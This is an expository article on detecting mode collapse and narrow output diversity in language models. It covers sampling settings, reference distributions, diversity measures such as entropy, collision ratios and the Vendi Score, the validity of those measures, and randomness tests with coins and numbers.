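# Detecting Mode Collapse and Narrow Output Diversity in Language Models Used for Research

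## What it means for a model's answers to be too narrow

Researchers use large language models to produce material in bulk, such as test items, stories, research ideas, and simulated survey answers. This assumes that a thousand answers from a model vary about as much as a thousand real examples would. Often they vary much less because the model keeps returning to a few default answers, a fault usually called mode collapse. The opposite fault, where answers vary more than real examples, also occurs but gets less attention.

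Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, repeatedly gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the prompt "Name a random city in the world" at default settings. The vast majority of the replies were "Valparaíso, Chile", with or without the user's chat history. Valparaíso is a valid answer, so neither a person who asks once nor a reviewer who checks the replies one at a time would find a fault. The replies are too narrow as a set, which becomes visible only when the prompt is repeated.

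In *Stochastic Streets* (2026), models prompted for random addresses in four major European cities repeatedly returned a limited set of streets, and some models also repeated particular house numbers. Some of the most famous streets were missing from the replies, so a researcher cannot predict a model's defaults by thinking of the best-known examples.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Suppose "Valparaíso" consists of three tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and each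 of the other two 0.99. The whole name then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.88. The output distribution is the set of all possible answers to one prompt with their probabilities. The default answer is the one that comes up most often when the prompt leaves the choice open.

Users can change how tokens are sampled without changing the model. The most common setting is temperature, written $T$, which raises each next-token probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, a temperature of 2 changes them to roughly 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.96, 0.03 and less than 0.01. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and those below 1 sharpen it, without changing the order of the candidates.

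Other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, it keeps the first two tokens in the example, so the last can never appear. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and min-p keeps those whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. Some commercial models do not offer all these settings. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message showing that the model accepted only the default temperature of 1, not 0.1.

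A researcher can estimate a model's output distribution from its answers alone by sending the same prompt many times, each in a new conversation so that the samples are independent. Asking for fifty cities in a single reply does not give independent samples, because each city depends on the ones already listed. A model can list fifty different cities in one reply and still, when asked for one, name the same city in nearly every new conversation.

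Developers shape these probabilities in stages. They first train a base model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example prompts with good answers. In preference training, they adjust it towards answers that people, or other models, rated above the alternatives. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a separate reward model to predict human ratings, then train the language model to give answers with high predicted ratings. Developers also train many recent models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. Any of these stages can move probability from one answer to another.

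### From image generators to language models

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier kind of image generator. In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Developers train the generator until its images pass as real. A mode is a peak in a distribution. In a collection of animal photographs, dogs might form one peak and horses another. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the name refers to a generator that reproduces only some of the peaks in its training data. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes mode collapse as many different random inputs leading to the same output. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. In partial collapse, a generator's images may share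 colours or textures, or show the same dog from several angles.

The term "mode collapse" came to be used for language models partly through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a LessWrong post by an employee of the AI safety company Conjecture. *Mysteries of mode collapse* compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, a post-trained relative. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply each time, saying that the question has no single answer, and it often put more than 99% of the probability on one next token. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probabilities fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

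Readers suggested that the post-trained model was just behaving as if at a low temperature, so *Mysteries of mode collapse* tested higher temperatures. At 1.4 the replies barely changed, and at 1.9 they broke down into nonsense without first becoming usefully varied. Another test changed words in the middle of a reply and let the model continue. The continuation fit the changed words but usually led back to the same ending. *Mysteries of mode collapse* calls such endings attractors.

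The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* blamed RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this, reporting that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. Commenters pointed to OpenAI's description of the method as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given the top score. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account. RLHF may still have contributed indirectly, since the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models whose training OpenAI had not specified. The observations of text-davinci-002's behaviour stand, but they don't show which kind of training produced it. "Mode collapse" is therefore best used to describe a pattern in a model's answers, without implying a cause.

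### Too narrow compared with what?

A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, treats mode collapse as a large rise in the model's confidence together with a fall in entropy, a standard measure of spread. Both changes are easy to measure, but a fall in entropy is not always a fault. If a base model names the capital of France correctly in 80% of samples and the assistant built from it does so in all of them, entropy has fallen because the answers are more accurate.

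The definition therefore needs a standard outside the model. This standard is called a reference distribution, and it is the spread of answers to which a researcher compares the model's, such as the even odds of a fair coin, the answers of a sample of people, or a body of published stories. Mode collapse means that the model concentrates on a few answers more than the reference distribution warrants. Over-dispersion means that its answers are more varied than the reference. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure both by calculating how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, or how similar they are on average, and dividing the model's figure by the reference's. A ratio above 1 is mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 is over-dispersion.

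Both faults occur in practice. When Skobelev and his co-authors compared programs written by four models with human solutions to the same problems, the ratios before any fine-tuning ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares the variance of 67 linguistic features in human and generated text. Models tended to vary less than people in four of five kinds of English, but more in spoken English. The extra variety in spoken English is no evidence that the models captured how people talk, since mistakes also add variety.

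Three other problems are easy to confuse with mode collapse:

- Model collapse, despite the name, is damage that builds up when developers train new models on the output of older ones, so that rare cases drop out of the data. Mode collapse can occur in a single model that has never seen generated text. The two are connected, because narrow output makes narrow training data.
- A shifted average is an error in the centre of the distribution. Suppose half of a human sample answers 2 on a ten-point scale and half answers 6. A model that always answers 4 has the average exactly right and no spread at all; a model that splits evenly between 5 and 9 has the right spread around the wrong average.
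- Verbatim memorisation is the reproduction of a particular passage from the training data. A memorised joke can become a default answer, but a request for the first line of a famous poem ought to produce memorised text. The reply to "Are bugs real?", for its part, adapted itself to altered wording, which a simple recitation would not do.

### Where the narrowness sits

Valparaíso is an example of narrowness within one prompt, where repeated samples for the same request agree too often. Narrowness across prompts means that different requests produce the same material, as when text-davinci-002 used almost the same template for "Are AIs real?" as for the question about bugs. Pooling answers from different prompts too early can hide narrowness within each prompt. Suppose a model has a hundred story prompts and writes every story for a given prompt with the same plot, but uses a different plot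 for each prompt. Ten stories per prompt make a thousand stories with a hundred plots, so the pool looks varied even though all ten stories for any one prompt share a plot.

Narrowness within one model means that the model repeats similar answers, while narrowness across models means that separately built models give similar answers to one another. Neither implies the other. If ten models are asked to name a city and each has a different most common answer, a researcher who draws on all ten gets at least ten cities. If they share the same most common answer, using ten models is scarcely better than using one.

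### Why the task decides

A model that answers "Paris" every time to a question about the capital of France matches its reference distribution perfectly. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) extend this point to eight kinds of task and ask what a user would count as a meaningful difference in each. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one correct answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. Repeated solutions to a mathematics problem should agree on the result but may use different methods. Riddles and stories should differ in their creative elements, not just their vocabulary.

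Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts tasks by their purpose into four normative contexts:

| Context | Purpose | Usual verdict on varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Correct facts and sound reasoning | A fault: variation means error |
| Interactional | Usefulness to the user, as in creative writing or brainstorming | Wanted: repetition is dull and unhelpful |
| Societal | Fair representation of people and cultures | Wanted: uniformity erases or stereotypes groups |
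| Safety | Reliable observance of limits | A fault: variation means an occasional unsafe answer |

One request can fall under several of these contexts at once. A person who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should get consistent medical facts and consistent warnings about dangerous doses, but a broad range of treatments. Each context also has exceptions. Differences in how programs are written are harmless if the programs all compute the same result, and a user who has stated a preference expects recommendations that respect it. Dhingra's scheme indicates whether a model should err toward more or less variety, but not by how much. If a researcher asks for a thousand fictional nurses, the societal context rules out making them all women, but deciding whether the share of men should match the actual workforce or be one half requires a reference distribution.

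*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a wide range of model failures as miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. Two of its four types concern confidence in factual claims and a model's assessment of its own competence. The other two concern the spread of answers. Probabilistic miscalibration is a failure to match a distribution stated in the prompt, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and anyone can check for it by counting the answers. Distributional miscalibration is a failure to cover the range of valid answers when the prompt states no distribution. The researcher then has to estimate one from a task or a population, so an apparent failure with stories or opinions may lie in the model or in the choice of reference distribution.

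Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. One of their examples of probabilistic miscalibration is a model that produced the name "Avery" 40 times more often than expected from the US population, although that standard comes from a census, not the prompt. "Name a random city in the world" is just as unclear, because "random" could mean that every city has an equal chance or that every city dweller does, and the prompt supplies no list of cities. Banayeeanzade and colleagues generally assume that all valid answers are equally desirable, which suits a request for a random US state but not one for a first name, since some names are far more common than others. The choice of standard hardly matters when a model answers "Valparaíso" most of the time, because no plausible standard would give one mid-sized port most of the answers. It matters a great deal when the most common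 answer makes up 8% of a model's answers and 5% of those in a human sample.

A good assistant can reasonably give its single best answer to someone who wants one suggestion for a holiday. But when a researcher collects a thousand answers and treats them as a sample, the research depends on those answers having a faithful spread.

Even when the task and the reference are settled, someone has to decide what counts as the same answer. This is easy for cities, but the interviews in *Beyond One Output* (2026) showed that people who work with model output have no agreed unit of variation for stories. A set of stories can be varied in plot and still use the same names. One participant described a prompt for a story about a boy and his pet where the plots could differ widely, but the boy was still called Joe and the dog Fido.

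## Measuring the spread of a set of answers

Once someone has decided which answers to treat as the same, a set of answers reduces to a count of each kind. Suppose a researcher asks a model twenty times for a metaphor about time, each time in a new conversation. Twelve replies compare time to a river, four to a thief, two to a weaver, one to a candle and one to a train. The five kinds have shares of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05.

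### Effective numbers

The simplest measure is the distinct count, the number of different kinds of answer, which is 5 here. It does not depend on how common each kind is, so it would still be 5 if sixteen replies were rivers and the other four kinds came up once each.

Shannon entropy does depend on the shares. Writing $p_i$ for the share of kind $i$,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

The twenty replies have an entropy $H$ of 1.16. That number means little on its own, so researchers often report the effective number of kinds, $e^H$, which is 3.2 here. A set with 3.2 equally common kinds would have the same entropy.

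Collision probability is the chance that two independent answers are the same:

$$C = \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

With the observed shares plugged in, $C$ is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.415. Its inverse, 2.4, is also an effective number. The plug-in figure tends to be too high, because it includes pairs in which a reply is matched with itself. The remedy is to count only pairs of different replies. With $n_i$ replies of kind $i$ and $n$ in total,

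$$\hat{C} = \frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{n(n-1)} = \frac{132 + 12 + 2}{380} = 0.384,$$

which gives an effective number of 2.6. Skobelev and colleagues used this formula for human survey answers. Over many samples it averages out to the true collision probability, whatever the sample size. It does break down when no two replies match: the estimate is then zero and the effective number infinite, which only means that the sample was too small.

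Why do the same replies give 5, 3.2 and 2.4? All three figures belong to one family, which ecologists call Hill numbers and use to count species:

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)} .$$

The order $q$ controls how much rare kinds contribute. At $q = 0$ a candle counts as much as a river, and the result is the number of distinct kinds. As $q$ approaches 1 the formula becomes $e^H$, and at $q = 2$ it is the inverse of the collision probability, to which the candle and the train contribute almost nothing. At infinite $q$ only the most common kind matters, and the result is 1/0.60, or 1.7. If each kind had come up four times, every order would give 5. A high order therefore suits a researcher worried about one dominant default, and a low order suits one who needs rare cases.

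### The collision ratio

None of these figures shows whether the replies are too narrow, because that takes a reference distribution. The collision ratio supplies the comparison:

$$R = \frac{C_{\text{model}}}{C_{\text{reference}}} .$$

Suppose the reference has a collision probability of 0.10, as it would with ten equally common metaphors. The unbiased estimate then gives an $R$ of about 3.8, which means that two of the model's replies are nearly four times as likely to match as two reference answers. The model's replies have 2.6 effective kinds, compared with 10 in the reference.

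With twenty replies, the standard error of the estimated collision probability is about 0.11, so any $R$ from 1.7 to 6 is plausible even if the reference is known exactly. The replies are too narrow, but it would be rash to report that they are 3.8 times too narrow.

$R$ also does not depend on which answers the model gives. A model that divides its replies equally between rivers and thieves has the same collision probability as a population that divides equally between candles and trains, so $R$ is 1 even though the two have no metaphor in common. However, Skobelev and colleagues proved that two collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A model that closely reproduces its reference must therefore have nearly the right spread.

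### Answers the sample missed

A type of answer with a true probability of 5% has a 36% chance of never appearing in twenty replies ($0.95^{20}$). At a probability of 1%, the chance is 82%. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that people easily mistake such unseen types for nonexistent ones. It also gives a formula for sample coverage: if $K$ types are equally likely, $n$ draws contain $K[1-(1-1/K)^n]$ of them on average. Twenty draws would show about 8.8 of ten equally likely metaphors, or about 18 of a hundred. Because the expected number depends on $n$, counts of distinct answers from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

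The Good–Turing method uses the kinds that came up exactly once to estimate the probability that the next reply will be a kind not yet seen. The estimate is the number of these singletons divided by the sample size. The candle and the train are singletons, so the next reply has roughly a 2/20, or 10%, chance of being something new. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the method while working on the Enigma code, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

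One justification is that any of the twenty replies could have come last. The last reply would have been new exactly when its kind appears only once in the set, which is true of two of the twenty. More precisely, the expected share of singletons in $n + 1$ draws equals the expected unseen probability after $n$ draws (*Forking*, 2026), so twenty replies strictly give an estimate of the unseen probability after nineteen.

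The argument holds only if the answers are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same. Separate conversations with one version of a model, one prompt and one set of sampling settings meet this condition. Pooling answers to different prompts requires further assumptions. The estimate also depends on how the answers are grouped, because a researcher who counts slow rivers and rivers in flood as different answers will usually find more singletons.

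Even when the assumptions hold, an estimate from a small sample is imprecise. In simulations with a hundred possible types, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the Good–Turing estimate closely followed the true figure on average and varied less as the sample grew. With only twenty replies, it varies a lot. If samples typically contain two singletons, about one in seven will contain none, and the estimate will be zero. We also can't tell from the 10% how many kinds are missing, which could be two metaphors or two hundred. The estimate covers only what this model would eventually produce, so it leaves out any metaphor that people often use but the model never does.

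### Texts that never match exactly

Two stories are almost never identical, so exact matching would make nearly any model look perfectly varied. The usual solution is a kernel, a function $k(x, y)$ that gives two texts a similarity between 0 and 1, with 1 for identical texts. The collision probability then becomes the expected similarity of two independent answers:

$$C_k = \mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')] .$$

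The kernel might compare code structure if the answers are programs. For prose, researchers usually turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, rescaled if necessary to lie between 0 and 1. The mean pairwise similarity is the average over all pairs of different answers.

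Rao's quadratic entropy is the average dissimilarity,

$$Q = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(1 - k(x_i, x_j)\big),$$

including each answer's comparison with itself. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, show that with cosine similarity and embeddings of length 1, $Q$ is the total variance of the embeddings. The mean pairwise similarity is $1 - \frac{n}{n-1}Q$, so the two measures carry the same information. $Q$ is convenient when researchers pool several models, because it divides exactly into variety within models and variety between them, provided each model contributes equally many answers. Ten models that each repeat a single answer, all entirely different, have a $Q$ of 0 within models and 0.9 in the pool.

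An average has a weakness that Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out: it becomes less sensitive as variety increases. Going from ten equally common, unrelated kinds to twenty moves $Q$ only from 0.90 to 0.95. Their alternative, the Vendi Score, is an effective number that doubles. It starts from the matrix $K$ of similarities between all pairs of answers. The eigenvalues of $K/n$, written $\lambda_i$, are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of shares in the entropy formula:

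$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big) .$$

If similarity is 1 within a kind and 0 between kinds, the eigenvalues are each kind's share of the answers, and the twenty metaphors score 3.2 as before. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds an order $q$, as in the Hill numbers. It recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

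Effective rank uses the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which describes how they vary around their average. It applies the same entropy formula to the matrix's eigenvalues divided by their sum, which are the shares of variance along separate directions. The participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, is a related measure and the counterpart of the inverse collision probability. Both measure how many directions the answers vary in, but not how far they vary.

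The difference shows up when the similarity between kinds changes. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of about 0.70 between replies that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. The table gives the measures for the twenty metaphors when the similarity between kinds is 0 and when it is 0.7, treating replies of the same kind as identical.

| Measure | Similarity of 0 between kinds | Similarity of 0.7 between kinds |
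|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Vendi Score | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Effective rank | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Both columns use the same counts, and the collision ratio $R$ differs most between them. With a similarity of 0.7 between kinds, the reference's expected similarity rises from 0.10 to 0.73, and $R$ falls from 3.8 to 1.1. An embedding-based ratio can therefore be only slightly above 1 even when narrowing is severe, and ratios from different kernels are not comparable.

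Effective rank stays at 3.1 because moving all the kinds closer together by the same proportion leaves the pattern of directions unchanged. The effect also appears in real data. Of the twelve metaphor topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, time had the least variety within models by Rao's measure but was among the most varied by effective rank and participation ratio. Most replies were close to the river metaphor, and the small remaining differences pointed in many directions.

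The result can also depend on the choice of embedding. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding trained to represent meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for models. With one trained to represent style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. The models' essays were about as varied as the human ones in content but far less varied in style, and a researcher who used only one of the embeddings would have missed one of these findings.

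### Varied words, one idea

An older group of measures compares wording directly. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number. Self-BLEU takes BLEU, a score for n-gram overlap from machine translation, and applies it to each text against the others in the set, so a high average means repetitive wording. These measures are cheap and easy to reproduce, but they fail when wording and ideas vary separately. Consider two sets of endings for a story about a lost dog:

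| One idea, varied wording | Three ideas, similar wording |
|---|---|
| The dog came home by itself. | The dog came home by itself. |
| By nightfall, Rex had wandered back unaided. | The dog came home with puppies. |
| Nobody found him; the old hound simply returned. | The dog came home as a ghost. |

All 18 two-word sequences in the left column are different, so its distinct-2 score is 1.00. The right column has 10 different sequences out of 16, a score of 0.63. Counting ideas reverses the ranking, because the left column has one idea and the right column has three.

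Grouping answers by meaning avoids this problem. A person, a trained classifier or a language model sorts the answers into groups, and the count-based formulas then apply to the groups. Entropy computed this way is called semantic entropy. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that semantic entropy's correlation with older measures varied across datasets, and argues that this is expected because those measures mostly capture wording. That explanation is reasonable, but entropy computed from a bad grouping would also correlate poorly with them, so the comparison cannot validate the method.

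Grouping again requires someone to decide which answers count as the same. They have to decide whether an ocean and a tide belong with the river, and how to count a reply that offers several metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 750 metaphors about time. The effective number was 6.2 when a reply with several metaphors counted once for each metaphor, and 1.9 among replies that gave only one.

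### Do the measures agree with people?

In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) tested diversity measures on sets of answers whose variety they already knew. Paid workers wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible, then rephrased one of them five times. A good measure should score the first set higher. Across three writing tasks, the correlation between the score and the type of set was 0.33 to 0.57 for distinct-n, 0.59 to 0.77 for the best embedding measure, and 0.63 to 0.85 for ratings by other people.

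When Tevet and Berant varied a model's temperature instead, distinct-n tracked the changes best, correlating with temperature at 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. They concluded that temperature mostly changes wording. At a temperature of 1.1, one set of endings for a story about a fire still included "It was a fire", along with a sentence that made no sense. The fact that a measure rises with temperature therefore doesn't show that it detects new ideas. Embedding measures also depended partly on wording, since they did substantially worse on a subset chosen to make distinct-n uninformative.

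Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. In pilot tests, raters gave lower diversity scores to badly written sets and struggled with sets of more than ten responses. Later work often uses a language model as the judge, which allows larger tests, but the model may not agree with people.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested twelve diversity measures on sets of short sentences, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as judge. When they asked GPT-4o directly which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second 87% of the time, even though they had randomized the order. When they had it score each set separately instead, its choices matched those of trained annotators 80.6% of the time. On their main dataset, Self-BLEU picked the same set as GPT-4o in 48% to 53% of cases, no better than chance, while embedding-based measures did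 so in 72% to 81%.

Much of Self-BLEU's poor result came from nonsensical or scrambled sentences. Its three-word version agreed with GPT-4o only 28% to 40% of the time on these, compared with 67% to 74% on well-formed sentences, because shuffling words creates new n-grams. Embedding measures did better, but most also gave nonsensical sentences a higher average diversity score than sensible ones. Any diversity score therefore needs to be reported with validity, the share of answers that are acceptable.

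Jain and colleagues compared automatic measures of diversity with the majority verdicts of eleven people on whether two responses differed in a meaningful way. Over 105 pairs of responses, the correlation with those verdicts was 0.28 for a measure based on file compression, 0.60 for a trained classifier from the benchmark NoveltyBench, 0.63 for vocabulary, and 0.78 for embeddings. Three language models that had been told which differences matter for each type of task reached 0.90 to 0.94, the best result for any automatic method in these studies, but there were only fifteen pairs per task type. In creative writing, where narrowing is a particular concern, the correlations were 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87 for the three language models and 0.79 for embeddings.

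Two other checks of model judges provide weaker support than their reported results suggest. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 89.9% of the time on 100 samples, close to the 91.6% agreement among people. That figure combines quality with genre, tone and style, and people agreed with each other noticeably less on the diversity measures. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes its human and model ratings on 18 prompts as highly correlated. Both sets of ratings favoured the same training method overall. However, the 18 pairs of scores it lists have a correlation of only about 0.4, so a judge can be good enough to compare two methods but unreliable on a single prompt.

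*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) found a similar pattern among automatic measures. Diversity scores from judges, embeddings and n-grams correlated moderately, at 0.55 to 0.67 across experimental conditions. Novelty scores were largely consistent about which prompts drew unusual responses, but much less so about which of ten responses to one prompt was the most unusual. The n-gram scores were near their maximum when the judge rated a set 2 or 3 out of 5, so they could hardly distinguish moderate variety from high variety. The performance of newer measures still depends on the task. *PLDiv* (2026) proposes a measure based on the geometric shape of a set of embeddings. When tested on Tevet and Berant's human ratings, the measure did well on dialogue and short prompts but less consistently on story endings.

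Embeddings are even less reliable for comparing individual pairs of answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether cosine similarity could show that two replies to the same prompt shared an idea, using labels from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A pair with the same idea typically had a higher similarity than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They argue that nobody has yet validated a measure of similarity in meaning at the scale and for the kinds of prompt that current claims about narrowing involve. Using a language model as the judge does not solve this problem, because such judges tend to favor text that resembles their own and their ratings change with the wording of the instructions.

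## Tests where the correct distribution is known

A model's coin flips are easier to check for narrowness than its stories, because one "heads" always matches another and a fair coin has a known distribution of one half each. To judge a set of stories, a researcher has to decide which ones count as the same and how varied they should be. Dice rolls, random digits and the random US states that Banayeeanzade and colleagues requested have the same advantages as coin flips. First names are slightly harder to test because someone has to choose the reference, such as a country's birth records, but they can still be matched exactly.

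When the correct probabilities are known, a researcher can measure error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. A model that gives heads 85% of the time when asked to flip a fair coin has a distance of 0.35. Fair coins and dice can only reveal mode collapse, since no distribution is more spread out than a uniform one. A biased coin can also reveal over-dispersion, as when the prompt asks for 90% heads and the model gives 70%.

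### Favourite numbers and names

In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked three assistants 1,000 times each for a random number between 1 and 10. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 each put more than 60% of the probability on 5. Mistral put over 25% on 8, and no model produced all ten numbers.

The "Avery" example comes from Mistral's answers in the same study. Gemma answered "Anya" about 40% of the time, although that name never occurred in a sample of US births from 2022. The study's entropies convert to effective numbers of about 24 names for Gemma, 26 for Llama 2 and 56 for Mistral, compared with 620 in the birth records.

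West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked whether base models have the same fault. They collected 1,500 random whole numbers between 0 and 10 from each of two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 base model and from each of four post-trained versions of both sizes. The base models' answers were fairly close to uniform. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and their chi-square deviation from uniform was roughly ten times as large or more. But 7 was also the base models' most common answer, so post-training probably amplified an existing tendency. The larger models deviated more than the smaller ones.

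Samples leave some doubt about small differences, so Ansari (2026, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*) calculated the probabilities directly from open models. The calculation includes the probability that the model stops after the number, because otherwise the probability of "1" would include the probability of "17". In all 15 pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained model's distribution was less uniform. For one version of Gemma, the total variation distance from uniform on numbers from 1 to 30 rose from 0.135 in the base model to 0.966 in the post-trained model, which put practically all the probability on 17.

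The models mostly agreed on 7 when choosing from 1 to 10, but with larger ranges no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the post-trained cases. Using several models may therefore add variety on some number tasks but very little on others.

People also favour certain numbers. In the older psychological studies that Ansari cites, 28% of 1,770 people who named a digit from 0 to 9 chose 7. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a much stronger preference in OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked for a uniform random number from 1 to 10, the model gave 7 in 97% of 200 requests. For the range 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of requests, which makes its collision ratio at least 61. When the prompt ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of requests.

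### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model can state a coin's bias correctly and still fail to reproduce it. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tested four models on 101 imaginary coins, with the probability of a 1 ranging from 0% to 100% in one-point steps. They made 100 separate requests per coin, each stating the probability and telling the model to explain its reasoning before answering 0 or 1. The observed share of 1s was off by an average of about 20 percentage points for each model.

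To check whether the models understood the task, Xiao and colleagues simulated flips of 11 such coins in ordinary software and asked Llama 3.1 which coins could have produced each set of flips. Llama was mostly right, but it did much worse on flips it had generated itself, because they contained too many 1s. Its total error over the 101 coins was 25.4 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 12.5 with the best wording, which gave both probabilities. The best wording differed from model to model, and longer reasoning did not consistently help.

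Jang and colleagues found an extreme version of the gap. They told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 requests. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. The model evidently used the instruction only to pick the likelier answer. It could describe the distributions almost perfectly, but this proves little about its knowledge because the prompt supplied the numbers. Xiao and colleagues' recognition test is better evidence because Llama had to work from the flips.

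Here the model has to put 70% of the probability on one answer and 30% on the other, so it can't always pick the likelier answer as it could for a factual question. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks, the top token was more than a million times as likely as the second most likely. At a temperature of 2, the highest setting available to them, it would still be about 1,100 times as likely, so the model would give the same answer almost every time at any usable temperature.

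### Rejection sampling

Xiao and colleagues' remedy adapts rejection sampling, a standard statistical method for drawing from one distribution by filtering draws from another. Suppose the goal is a coin that gives 1 with a probability of 30% and 0 with a probability of 70%. The method works as follows:

1. Ordinary software flips a fair coin and proposes the result.
2. If the proposal is a 0, keep it.
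3. If the proposal is a 1, keep it with a probability of 3/7 and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until there are enough results.

Out of 140 proposals, about 70 are 0s, which all stay, and 70 are 1s, of which 30 stay. The remaining 100 results include 30 1s, as required. In general, the probability of keeping a proposal $x$ is

$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)},$$

where $P$ is the target distribution, $Q$ is the distribution of proposals, and $M$ is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$. In the example $M$ is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4.

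In verbalized rejection sampling, the model receives a prompt that describes the target and proposal distributions in words and gives a proposed value, which the model then accepts or rejects. This reduced Llama's total error from 19.8 to 6.1, averaged over four wordings of the prompt. A perfect sampler would score about 3.1 because of chance variation in 100 flips, so the method removed most of the avoidable error. Error also fell for the other three models, in most cases by more than half.

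This is surprising because keeping a 1 with probability 3/7 is itself a biased coin flip. Part of the explanation is that one of the two decisions requires no randomness, and the models handled it well. A mistake in the other decision affects only some of the results. If the model keeps 33% of the 1s instead of 43%, the final share of 1s is about 25% instead of 30%, so a 10-point error shrinks to 5 points.

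The prompt itself also helps. When Xiao and colleagues always proposed a 1 and measured only how accurately Llama accepted it, the error was 11.9, well below 19.8. Llama often calculated the acceptance probability incorrectly, and instructions for calculating it properly raised the full method's error to 7.4, so better arithmetic does not explain the improvement. The method is more useful for understanding the failure than for generating data, because the software that makes its random proposals could flip the biased coin itself.

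### One long batch or many separate requests

Models pass more tests of randomness when they produce many values in one reply than when they produce each value in a separate request. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. Each model produced 1,000 values in one batch and another 1,000 in separate requests. A model passed if a statistical test at the 1% level found no significant difference between its values and the correct distribution. In batches, the median model passed on one distribution and the best passed on six. With separate requests, ten models passed on none and the other passed on one.

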